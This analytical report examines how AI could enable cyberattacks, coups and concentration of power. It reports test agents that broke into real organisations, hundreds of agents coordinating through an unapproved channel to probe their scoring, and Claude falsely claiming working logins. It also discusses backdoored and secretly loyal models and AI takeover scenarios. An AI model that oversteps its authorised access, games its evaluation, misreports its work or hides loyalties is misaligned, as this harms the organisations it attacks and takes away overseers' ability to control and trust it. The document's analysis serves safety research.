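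Safeguards are the main thing stopping customers from using these abilities. OpenAI reports that in tests that tried to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. If each reworded request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.915^{20}$). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. Even so, refusals alone would probably not stop a patient attacker.

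Safeguards on a closed model don't stop anyone who can download a comparable open model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best freely downloadable models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds, anyone could download a model with Astra's abilities between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't show whether open models will match the recent large jumps in ability. The lag was longer, up to seven months, on cyber ranges, which require an agent to keep working through a long attack.

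### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught a group using Claude for espionage, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also falsely reported having working logins and presented public information as secret.

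Anthropic discovered the campaign in September by monitoring its own customers, then closed the accounts and warned the victims. The estimate of Claude's share of the work comes only from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to check. Whatever the exact share, people chose the targets and wanted the stolen information.

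In 2025 and 2026, another intruder, still unidentified, used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports Dragos's finding that Claude, on its own, identified one of the utility's systems as close to its operational technology and a potentially valuable target. The attempt to reach that technology failed. Dragos found that the models greatly sped up the use of existing methods of attacking industrial equipment but produced no new ones.

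The most worrying detail is that Claude focused on the industrial system without being prompted. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that industrial attacks differ mainly in how well the attacker understands the machinery. A model that can tell a novice which computer matters gives them some of that understanding, but not knowledge of a particular site.

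In August 2026, five US agencies described a continuing campaign of AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). According to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), the attackers used AI-generated tools against Siemens controllers in the United States, and water and energy were among the sectors they targeted most. But *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, 2026) describes the activity as mainly exploration, preparation and testing. US agencies have confirmed that attackers used AI-made tools against operational technology, but have not confirmed that the tools caused any physical damage.

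A second wave of attacks on supermarket refrigerators spread across at least six European countries that November. Experts blamed exposed controllers, old software and weak passwords, and found no evidence that AI was involved, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

### Automated attacks in late 2026

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, suffered a cyber attack in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The government took some services offline as a precaution, including the websites for state pensions and universal credit, and some stayed offline for more than 48 hours. The department assigned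 600 extra staff to its telephone lines, and regular payments continued.

The government hasn't named the attackers or the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating Burnham's assessment as the result of a finished investigation. The department has found no evidence so far that customer data was lost, and the attackers did not show that they could redirect pension payments. As at Colonial Pipeline, much of the disruption came from the owner's decision to switch systems off.

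The DWP attack came during what the NCSC calls a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking software, and the model plans each step and adapts when one fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch counted 8,105 computers running such systems. CISA has linked these systems to incidents at critical infrastructure organisations, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026), though a break-in at a utility's offices would count as such an incident.

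In the NCSC's view, these systems mostly exploit old weaknesses such as leaked or default passwords. They add speed, persistence and low cost. The low cost can make small targets worth attacking. Suppose a gang has a one-in-two chance of earning \$1,000 from a break-in, so its expected income is \$500. Paying an expert \$100 an hour for 20 hours would cost \$2,000, so the gang would lose \$1,500 on average and leave that target alone. If an agent can do the same work for \$168, the gang makes an average profit of \$332. A town's water company may have been safe partly because attackers didn't think it was worth an expert's time.

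### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files without authorisation on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which millions of people use. The agent would have had to do far more than read files to direct Medicare's payments.

A much larger break-in followed in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack, and between 11 and 13 July some of the agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it then moved to contain them.

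METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board it hadn't approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

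Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. During hacking tests dating back to April, three of its models broke into three real organisations because of mistakes in the test setup. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one kept for internal use. Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

The Anthropic cases look mostly like accidents, similar to a crew firing on the wrong target in a military exercise. The developers wanted the models to attack something but failed to ensure that they could reach only simulated systems. The Hugging Face case is harder to explain as an accident, because hundreds of agents cooperated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved, apparently to learn how their own work was scored.

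OpenAI says its own tests show that Astra, which it released after these incidents, is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Better behaviour in tests is welcome, but good scores should be interpreted carefully because some agents study how a test scores them.

### Money and lasting control

None of these incidents is known to involve an agent gathering wealth for itself or trying to keep control of a system indefinitely. The spies were after information, as apparently were the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Some people have used agents to get money for themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above \$500,000. The agent that billed strangers in Bottleneck Labs' trial came closer to seeking money by itself, but its task was to make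 money.

The Hugging Face attack supports one part of the theory of instrumental convergence. Like Omohundro's chess robot, OpenAI's agents seem to have broken into somebody else's computers because it would help with their task. An agent with a narrow goal and a weak boundary can commit a serious intrusion without wanting power.

These cases don't test the stronger prediction that agents would collect general-purpose resources and protect themselves from shutdown. The agents' tasks ended within days and their developers paid for the computers, so savings would have been almost useless to them. An agent running a company for three years would have more reason to keep money in reserve, so the absence of hoarding in a short hacking test is weak evidence about how that agent would behave. An agent could also have hidden money or access without anyone noticing.

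Lasting control would require much more than these agents have shown. They got into systems whose owners weren't expecting them, and no public account describes an agent keeping control of a critical system while its engineers tried to take it back. Zero Energy's models stop when they gain control of the research computers, which is roughly when a real owner would start to resist.

### AI used for defence

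Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only a limited group of partners access to Mythos Preview, for defensive work (Airbus Protect, 2026). This gives them time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. In Britain, teams spent a month using frontier models to scan the code of nine government organisations, according to Intertek (2026). AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

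AI may also help after a break-in. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* describes a model that produced a solid first pass at an industrial investigation in about ten minutes, compared with an estimated 120 hours for one of the company's best analysts. Insane Cyber sells industrial security, and its example is a single investigation, so other investigations may not save as much time. For the many utilities that have no such analyst, a useful first pass would still be a considerable improvement.

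The defenders' advantage depends on how quickly they can repair the flaws they find. A large software company might fix a flaw within days and send the update to its customers automatically. Owners of industrial equipment are much slower, and some can't repair their equipment at all. Danfoss, the maker of many of the hacked refrigeration controllers, said most of the affected systems no longer received updates. If AI finds a new flaw in such a controller, the owner must disconnect or replace the controller, while an attacker can use the flaw at once. Because industrial equipment stays in service for decades, a head start of four to seven months gives its owners little time to respond.

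In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC says that an attacker can let an agent try things without caring what it breaks, but a defender's agent that blocks the wrong connection might stop a business from working. Organisations therefore have to agree beforehand on what an agent may do without human approval. Chismon suggests starting with the lowest-risk actions, which often means having the agent advise a person, and warns that automated defence may struggle to keep up with automated attack.

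For now, attackers probably have the advantage where owners neglect basic security, and defenders where owners can make repairs quickly. The NCSC's figures suggest that such neglect is common. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents in the year to August 2026 began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Owners don't need a frontier model to remove a forgotten controller from the internet, and doing so would thwart human intruders and AI agents alike.

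An agent that only gives advice may be too slow to stop an attack that finishes overnight. A water company could give its agent standing authority to disconnect pumps and lock accounts without waiting for staff, but it would then need some way to overrule the agent if the agent were misaligned or an intruder took it over.

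## When AI labour replaces human cooperation

Rulers and owners have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line obeyed, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within weeks.

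The need for cooperation also limits what money can buy, because each additional recruit might go to the police. If the risk is 1 per cent for each person, a plot of 300 people has about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of three has a 97 per cent chance. An AI system that could do the work of the other 297 would be worth far more to a plotter than the wages it saved, because the plot would be much more likely to stay secret.

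### Why soldiers' expectations decide coups

*Seizing Power*, a study of military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of the attempts failed. According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else does, rather than a contest won by the side with more soldiers or more public support. The plotters' main task is to convince the rest of the military that they have already won, which is why they so often seize the main radio station.

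Suppose an officer thinks that a coup has a chance $p$ of succeeding. If he backs it and it fails, he suffers a cost $C$, perhaps a long prison sentence. If he resists and it succeeds, he suffers a cost $K$. Backing the coup is the safer choice when

$$pK > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+K}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad for him, he should back the coup once he thinks it more likely than not to succeed, even if he dislikes its leaders. If backing a failed coup would be four times as bad as the other mistake, he should wait until $p$ is above 80 per cent. Plotters therefore try to raise everyone's estimate of $p$ as early as they can. Singh told WNYC Studios' *breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition* that plotters' claims to be in control are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations".

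A coup may need very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought.

Refusals also affect what other people expect to happen. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow and announced they had taken power. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the parliament building and denounced them. Some army units sided with him, and a KGB special unit refused to storm the building. Each visible refusal made the next one safer, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

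People presumably attempt coups mostly where they expect to win, so a success rate of one half doesn't mean that plotters would have an even chance in every country. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* gives a similar rate for the 1970s, when there were about a dozen attempts a year. Coups are very rare in established democracies. Soldiers there expect one another to obey the law, so $p$ starts close to zero.

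### Soldiers who can't refuse

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection. They assume AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They acknowledge that these capabilities were far beyond the AI of 2025.

One danger is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys a single leader. This could happen openly. In one scenario, a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots must obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train the robots to follow both his orders and the law without settling which comes first. Davidson says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that US law might permit this because the Constitution's framers never considered a robot army, though he thinks it would go against their clear intention.

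A robot of this kind wouldn't weigh the odds as the officer does, because it has no career or family to protect. Davidson thinks a tenth of the leader's robots could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In government offices, similar systems could replace officials who might refuse to draw up a list of the leader's opponents. That would help with an executive coup, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits that courts and legislatures place on his power.

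Armed forces are a long way from replacing human cooperation with AI. Software can draft a battle plan, but people still have to load, fuel and repair the drones that carry it out. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs \$18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below \$1, but a lower price won't make robots much use to an army until they can do a soldier's work. The delay gives legislatures time to set rules. It offers less protection against a leader who automates government offices, since office work mostly needs software. If ten soldiers can carry out a coup, an army could also become dangerous long before it was fully automated.

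AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, since developers already train them to turn down many harmful requests. However, copies of one model don't make independent decisions the way people do. If each of 50 soldiers has an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing an order, the chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5 per cent. Fifty copies of the same model, given the same order, will probably all obey or all refuse. A leader with a private copy could try thousands of wordings until he found one that worked. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI systems to have less information than soldiers about what is happening around them, and therefore to be easier to deceive.

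### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve whoever bought it but works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues consider the chief executive of an AI company the most likely person to create one. In their account, AI systems first take over the company's research. The chief executive then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the company's systems design or run military equipment, and he can order a coup.

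An executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty to himself into an AI system sold to the army would at present need engineers to prepare the training data and change the code, and any of them could go to the board or a newspaper. If AI systems did this work instead, he would no longer need those engineers. The army could still refuse to buy the product, but only if its inspectors found the hidden loyalty.

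In 2024, Anthropic and its collaborators trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues treat this work as a proof of concept for hidden loyalties in AI systems, but they distinguish a fixed response to a trigger from a loyalty that a system pursues flexibly in new situations, which would be much harder to build.

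The loyalty would also be hard to conceal for long. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might discover it five years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't control every drone directly, so it would have to spread the loyalty through hundreds of specialised systems while military contractors checked the designs.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also objected that a chief executive who has seen his AI hide a loyalty from others has reason to fear that it is hiding one from him, and that even a 5 per cent risk might deter somebody with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the system has already accepted some risk of that kind, and that its private tests could be much better than the ones it had taught the system to pass. But he agreed that a plotter would want to get his AI into the military before competitors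 did, and that fear of misalignment would discourage him from rushing.

### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else. Its members could consult AI strategists, hackers and weapons designers without telling any human experts their plans. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a group might take over robots the army already owns, or secretly build weapons in automated factories.

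In another of their scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers with exclusive access to the most advanced hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The adviser serves the same purpose as Singh's radio station, but it speaks to each officer privately and can answer his doubts.

Rivals with equally good AI could use it to discover the plan and defend themselves, and Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup would be much harder if everyone had access. In hacking, the best closed models have recently been only months ahead of freely downloadable ones. But Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. At that pace, a rival four months behind would in effect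 be three years behind. The case that a lone group could gain an overwhelming lead depends heavily on this one researcher's forecast of something that has not happened.

Rivals' AI would be less help against singular loyalty. A parliament might have an excellent AI system of its own, but it couldn't install that system on robots the government controls.

### How many workers computing capacity buys

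If AI systems did the work, a plotter would spend money on chips and electricity instead of wages. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, estimated how large such a workforce could be in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposed that training a human-level system takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run the system for

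$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

The computing power used to train the AI is enough to run 317 million copies of it for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the US armed forces, which have less than a hundredth as many people, including reserves. If training took only three months, the same computers could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

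The result holds only if the system can do any job that a person can do remotely and the computers run copies as efficiently as they trained the original. Both figures are adjusted from estimates in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computing an AI system might need. Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run a copy is a tenth of her central estimate. This figure is so uncertain that Davidson and colleagues project the largest AI company could run anywhere from one million to ten billion human-level copies in 2030, a range due entirely to disagreement about how much computing a brain uses.

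Karnofsky's figures are very different from those of recent systems. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, a two-thousandth of his training figure, though newer models have probably used more. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Developers rarely disclose the size of their best models, but a model that used 100 billion parameters at a time would need $6.6 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second to write at GPT-6 Astra's speed of 33 tokens a second.

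| Assumptions | Training (operations) | Running one copy (operations a second) | Copies for one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's | $10^{30}$ | $10^{14}$ | 317 million |
| Karnofsky's, with Cotra's central running cost | $10^{30}$ | $10^{15}$ | 32 million |
| Grok 4's training and a 100-billion-parameter model | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{12}$ | 2.4 million |

The copies in the last row would not be human-level workers, because today's models can't do everything a remote employee can. But Karnofsky's central point holds. Training a leading model takes so much more computing power than running one copy of it that whoever can train one can also run a very large number of copies.

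At list prices, renting a copy of Astra that writes without pause costs \$143 a day, so 317 million copies would cost about \$16.5 trillion a year, roughly half of US annual output. A million copies would cost \$52 billion a year, which a large government could afford. Each copy costs about \$6 an hour for writing alone, or about \$51 if it also reads as much for each word written as Bottleneck Labs' agents did, before any discount for repeated text. At \$51 an hour, AI labour isn't obviously cheaper than skilled people, but prices can change quickly. OpenAI's next version of Astra more than halved the cost of breaking into the UK government's hardest test network.

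Karnofsky imagines the copies working together against humanity. He expects them to recruit human allies and operate robots remotely because they have no bodies. This plan requires allies more dependable than hired strangers. He also denies that competing AI companies would keep one another in check, because he thinks the outcome depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of people. That assumes AI systems from rival developers would side with one another. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they all belonged to OpenAI and were taking the same test.

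Computing capacity also depends on people who can refuse to provide it. Someone who rents capacity to run a million copies of an AI system relies on the cloud company's staff, who could switch the copies off. The head of an AI company that owns its data centres has fewer outsiders to persuade, but still needs electricity and replacement chips.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose power without anyone planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed as workers. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

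Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper at most jobs. A firm that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, so even reluctant managers automate. Wages shrink as a share of income, and people have less to spend, so businesses respond less to what they want. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose influence in this way without anyone giving an unlawful order that others could refuse.

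Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people stay well off through investments or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often invest little in their people because they don't depend on taxing them, and Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent, and each \$1 it spends on schools raises people's future wages by \$4. It gets back \$1.20, so the schools pay for themselves. If competition from AI cuts the wage gain to \$2, the government gets back 60 cents, and one interested only in revenue would stop funding schools.

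Drago and Laine worry mostly about powerful people who no longer need everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the powerful may eventually lose control too, as they hand more decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive and to spread it widely, which would keep people economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone has a workable plan yet.

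The comparison with oil has exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in the 1960s and which saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies spend generously on them, largely because they vote. These cases suggest that political rights can protect people whose labour a government doesn't need. They are weaker evidence about a society that needs almost nobody's labour, because a government that ignored Norwegian voters or cheated pensioners today would still face millions of workers who could strike.

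*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If AI seriously damaged economies and governments, it might also disrupt the supply of chips and electricity that further progress needs. That could stop the loss of influence, but the economic collapse would itself be harmful.

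### Safeguards and how far anyone has adopted them

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when users order them to. This would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar rules but point out their main weakness, which is that the law may be unclear in the crisis where it matters most. If the president and parliament each claim to be acting legally, the AI must decide whom to believe. Training it to obey a committee or a court without question would let that body stage a coup.

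Some developers have written rules for their models. OpenAI's rules of February 2025 told its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. But the constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also makes specialised models that don't fully fit it. Military AI had no comparable rule when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They describe those systems as following instructions, while their human operators are responsible for obeying the law.

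Audits for hidden loyalties are at an earlier stage. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team that could not examine the model's inner workings or training data. An army that can only talk to the system it is buying is in the same position as that team. Anthropic's 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4 includes a search for hidden goals, but a chief executive might be able to influence a company's audit of its own model. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to examine models and their training data, and they want security to be strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering.

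They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. In July 2025 the US defence department signed contracts worth up to \$200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted access to the best technology, but the contracts also made it less dependent on any one company. The department has since excluded Anthropic, in part because it feared that Claude would refuse work the department had authorised. A government that sees refusal as a defect in a supplier is unlikely to require AI that refuses unlawful orders.

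Using several suppliers gives less protection than it appears to if most of the systems would do nothing during a coup. Davidson thinks a tenth of the force could be enough for a coup, and with ten suppliers of equal size, one secretly loyal system would provide that. To stop the coup, the other nine would have to resist, so their designers would have to trust them to use force based on their own judgment of who is breaking the law.

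## Why a lead in resources might grow: the models

The fifth link in the argument is that each gain makes the next one easier. A lead could grow because the leader's wealth increases faster than everyone else's, which needn't make anyone poorer, or because the leader uses its resources to take those of others. Simple arithmetic describes peaceful growth, and economists' models of conflict describe seizure. The models show what would have to be true for a lead to grow, but they can't prove that it will.

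### Growing faster than everyone else

Suppose that one actor's resources, $x$, grow by a fraction $a$ each year and that everyone else's combined resources, $y$, grow by a fraction $b$. After a year, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{x_{\text{next}}}{y_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1+a}{1+b} \times \frac{x}{y}$$

An actor with 1 per cent of all wealth has one ninety-ninth as much as everyone else combined, so that ratio must grow 99-fold before the actor owns half. The table assumes that everyone else's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year.

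| Actor's growth per year | Years to go from 1% to half of all wealth |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 239 |
| 10% | 70 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 100% | 7 |

These rates are net of spending. An actor that earns 20 per cent a year but spends half of it on labour, bribes and campaign donations grows by only 10 per cent a year, and needs 70 years instead of 30. Buying influence slows growth unless the influence brings in money.

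Wealth that grows at a steady 20 per cent a year compounds as savings do, because each year's gain earns more in the next, but the percentage rate never rises. The fifth link is a stronger claim if it means that the growth rate itself increases with the actor's share. Suppose the actor's growth rate is 3 per cent a year plus 0.4 percentage points for every 1 per cent of the world's wealth it holds. It would then need about 130 years to go from 1 per cent of the world's wealth to 2 per cent, but only about nine years to go from 25 per cent to half. This kind of compounding makes a large lead dangerous but does very little for an actor with a modest start, which would first need some other source of fast growth.

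The arithmetic holds only if the gap in growth rates lasts. A business that grows by 20 per cent a year usually attracts imitators, who compete for its customers and staff. AI could maintain the gap if the leader's systems improved faster than rivals could copy them, as in Davidson's forecast of three years' progress in four months.

It also assumes that total wealth grows faster as the actor gets bigger. If the actor owns half of all wealth and grows by 20 per cent a year, total wealth has to grow by 11.5 per cent a year for everyone else's to keep growing at 3 per cent. If total wealth grew by only 3 per cent, everyone else's would shrink by 14 per cent. Most people would object to that, and the actor would then have to win a conflict to keep growing.

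### How much an advantage counts in a conflict

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning a conflict from the resources each commits. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides commit $x$ and $y$, the first side's chance is

$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) applies such formulas to wars, elections, strikes, lawsuits and quarrels between siblings. The number $m$ measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. When $m$ is close to 0, each side has about an even chance, whatever its resources. When $m$ is 1, a side with 60 per cent of the resources wins 60 per cent of the time. When $m$ is very large, the bigger side almost always wins, however small its advantage.

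The same formula can describe how two sides divide a prize. Suppose they fight repeatedly, commit everything they have each time, and start each round with the share they won in the last. Since $p/(1-p) = (x/y)^m$, each round raises the ratio of their shares to the power $m$. The table shows how this changes the share of a side that starts with 60 per cent.

| Decisiveness | After one round | After two | After three |
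| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $m = 0.5$ | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| $m = 1$ | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $m = 2$ | 69% | 84% | 96% |

In this model, therefore, a lead compounds through conflict only if $m$ is above 1. Below that, fighting shrinks the lead. The threshold is the same if the winner takes everything. With $m$ at 0.5, a side that stakes its 60 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of winning it all, so on average it would do better not to fight. With $m$ at 2, it gains on average but still loses everything almost a third of the time.

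When $m$ is high, the side with fewer resources loses much of what it has. With $m$ at 2, a side that starts with 10 per cent of the resources falls to about 1 per cent after one round. A misaligned AI system or a small group of plotters would normally start far behind the rest of society, so decisive conflict would work against it unless it first grew peacefully, hid its intentions or found weaker opponents.

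Hirshleifer's main purpose was to compare Tullock's formula with one based on the difference between the two sides' resources:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(y-x)}}$$

Here $k$ takes the place of $m$. A side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize, whereas in Tullock's formula it loses everything to an opponent who commits anything. Hirshleifer's formula can therefore explain why one side sometimes gives in and why two sides sometimes don't fight. In one of his examples, a side that values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units of effort. Its opponent, which values the prize at 100, commits nothing and still keeps a chance or share of 6.7 per cent.

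The choice of formula matters when both sides are growing. Under the difference formula with $k$ at 0.04, a side with 60 units beats a side with 40 about 69 per cent of the time. If both become ten times richer, the gap grows from 20 units to 200, and the richer side wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Under Tullock's formula, the richer side's chance of winning wouldn't change, because the ratio is the same. So under the difference formula, a leader could become almost certain to win just by growing at the same rate as its rival.

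Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit conflicts with full information, open ground and weapons that don't lose effectiveness. He thinks the difference formula suits conflicts where the losers have refuges and the winners get tired and distracted. AI could shift some conflicts towards the first kind, since software doesn't tire and could search for hidden opponents. Losers might then keep much less than they usually have in the past.

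Neither formula gives the value of $m$ or $k$ in a real conflict, and the attacks on critical systems suggest that it varies widely. Doubling the attackers' budget in Ukraine would probably not have stopped engineers from closing circuit breakers by hand. In the UK government's hardest simulated network, by contrast, one OpenAI model never succeeded and its successor always did. A moderate advantage may decide a contest between two pieces of software but make almost no difference when people can operate the equipment by hand.

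### Why the poorer side may catch up

Real opponents rarely commit everything to a fight, because they also want to produce something. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that this often narrows the gap between a richer and a poorer side, because the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. The gap widens only if conflict is decisive enough. Hirshleifer uses the paradox to explain why political systems often move income from rich to poor.

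In the model, as Heley (2022) describes it in *The Paradox of Power*, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything both sides produce goes into a common pool, and Tullock's formula divides it according to how much each side put into fighting. A side that moves a unit of resources from production to fighting gets a larger share of a smaller pool.

In the simplest case, the pool is the sum of what the two sides put into production. Suppose one side has 60 units, the other has 40, and $m$ is 1. Each side does best by putting 25 units into fighting, given what the other does. They produce 35 and 15, which makes a pool of 50, and each takes half, so the richer side loses its whole lead. The poorer side has spent 63 per cent of its resources on fighting, compared with 42 per cent for the richer side.

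The result is the same when $m$ is 2, except that both sides fight harder and have less to share. In the earlier table, the same starting point and the same $m$ gave the richer side 69 per cent after one round, because both sides had to commit everything. Here they can choose how much to commit, so an $m$ above 1 is not always enough for a lead to grow.

A very large lead is harder to overcome. If resources are split 80 to 20, the poorer side puts everything into fighting. It gets about 45 per cent of the pool when $m$ is 1 and about 30 per cent when $m$ is 2. When $m$ is 4, it gets only about 15 per cent, less than its initial 20 per cent share, so the richer side's share has grown.

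AI might undermine the assumption that a unit of fighting effort is equally effective on both sides. Suppose the side with 60 units has much better AI, which makes each unit it puts into fighting four times as effective. Even with $m$ at 1, that side now takes two-thirds of the pool, more than the 60 per cent it started with, while putting only half as much into fighting as its opponent. Fighting harder does less to help the poorer side if its AI is much worse. This is one reason it matters how quickly the abilities of the best closed models reach everyone else.

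The model also covers only one round, so neither side considers how winning now would help it later. In *Fighting against the odds*, Mehlum and Moene (2005) give whoever already holds power an advantage, such as control of the army and police. Winning one round may then secure the next, so the prize is larger than the immediate income. They find that fighting can intensify as the two sides become more unequal, whereas one-round models usually imply the opposite. A critical system that gave its holder an advantage in the next conflict would be a prize of this kind.

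If conflict becomes decisive enough, the rivalry may end. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studies groups that seize and defend resources with no authority above them. This arrangement lasts only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it can dissolve into disorder or give way to a hierarchy.

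### Taking from the weakest first

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy in which people take what they want instead of buying it. Everyone has a fixed rank in strength, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. If the goods are houses, the strongest person picks the best house, the second strongest picks the best of the rest, and so on. If people bought the houses with gold instead, and stronger people were also richer, everyone would get the same house as before.

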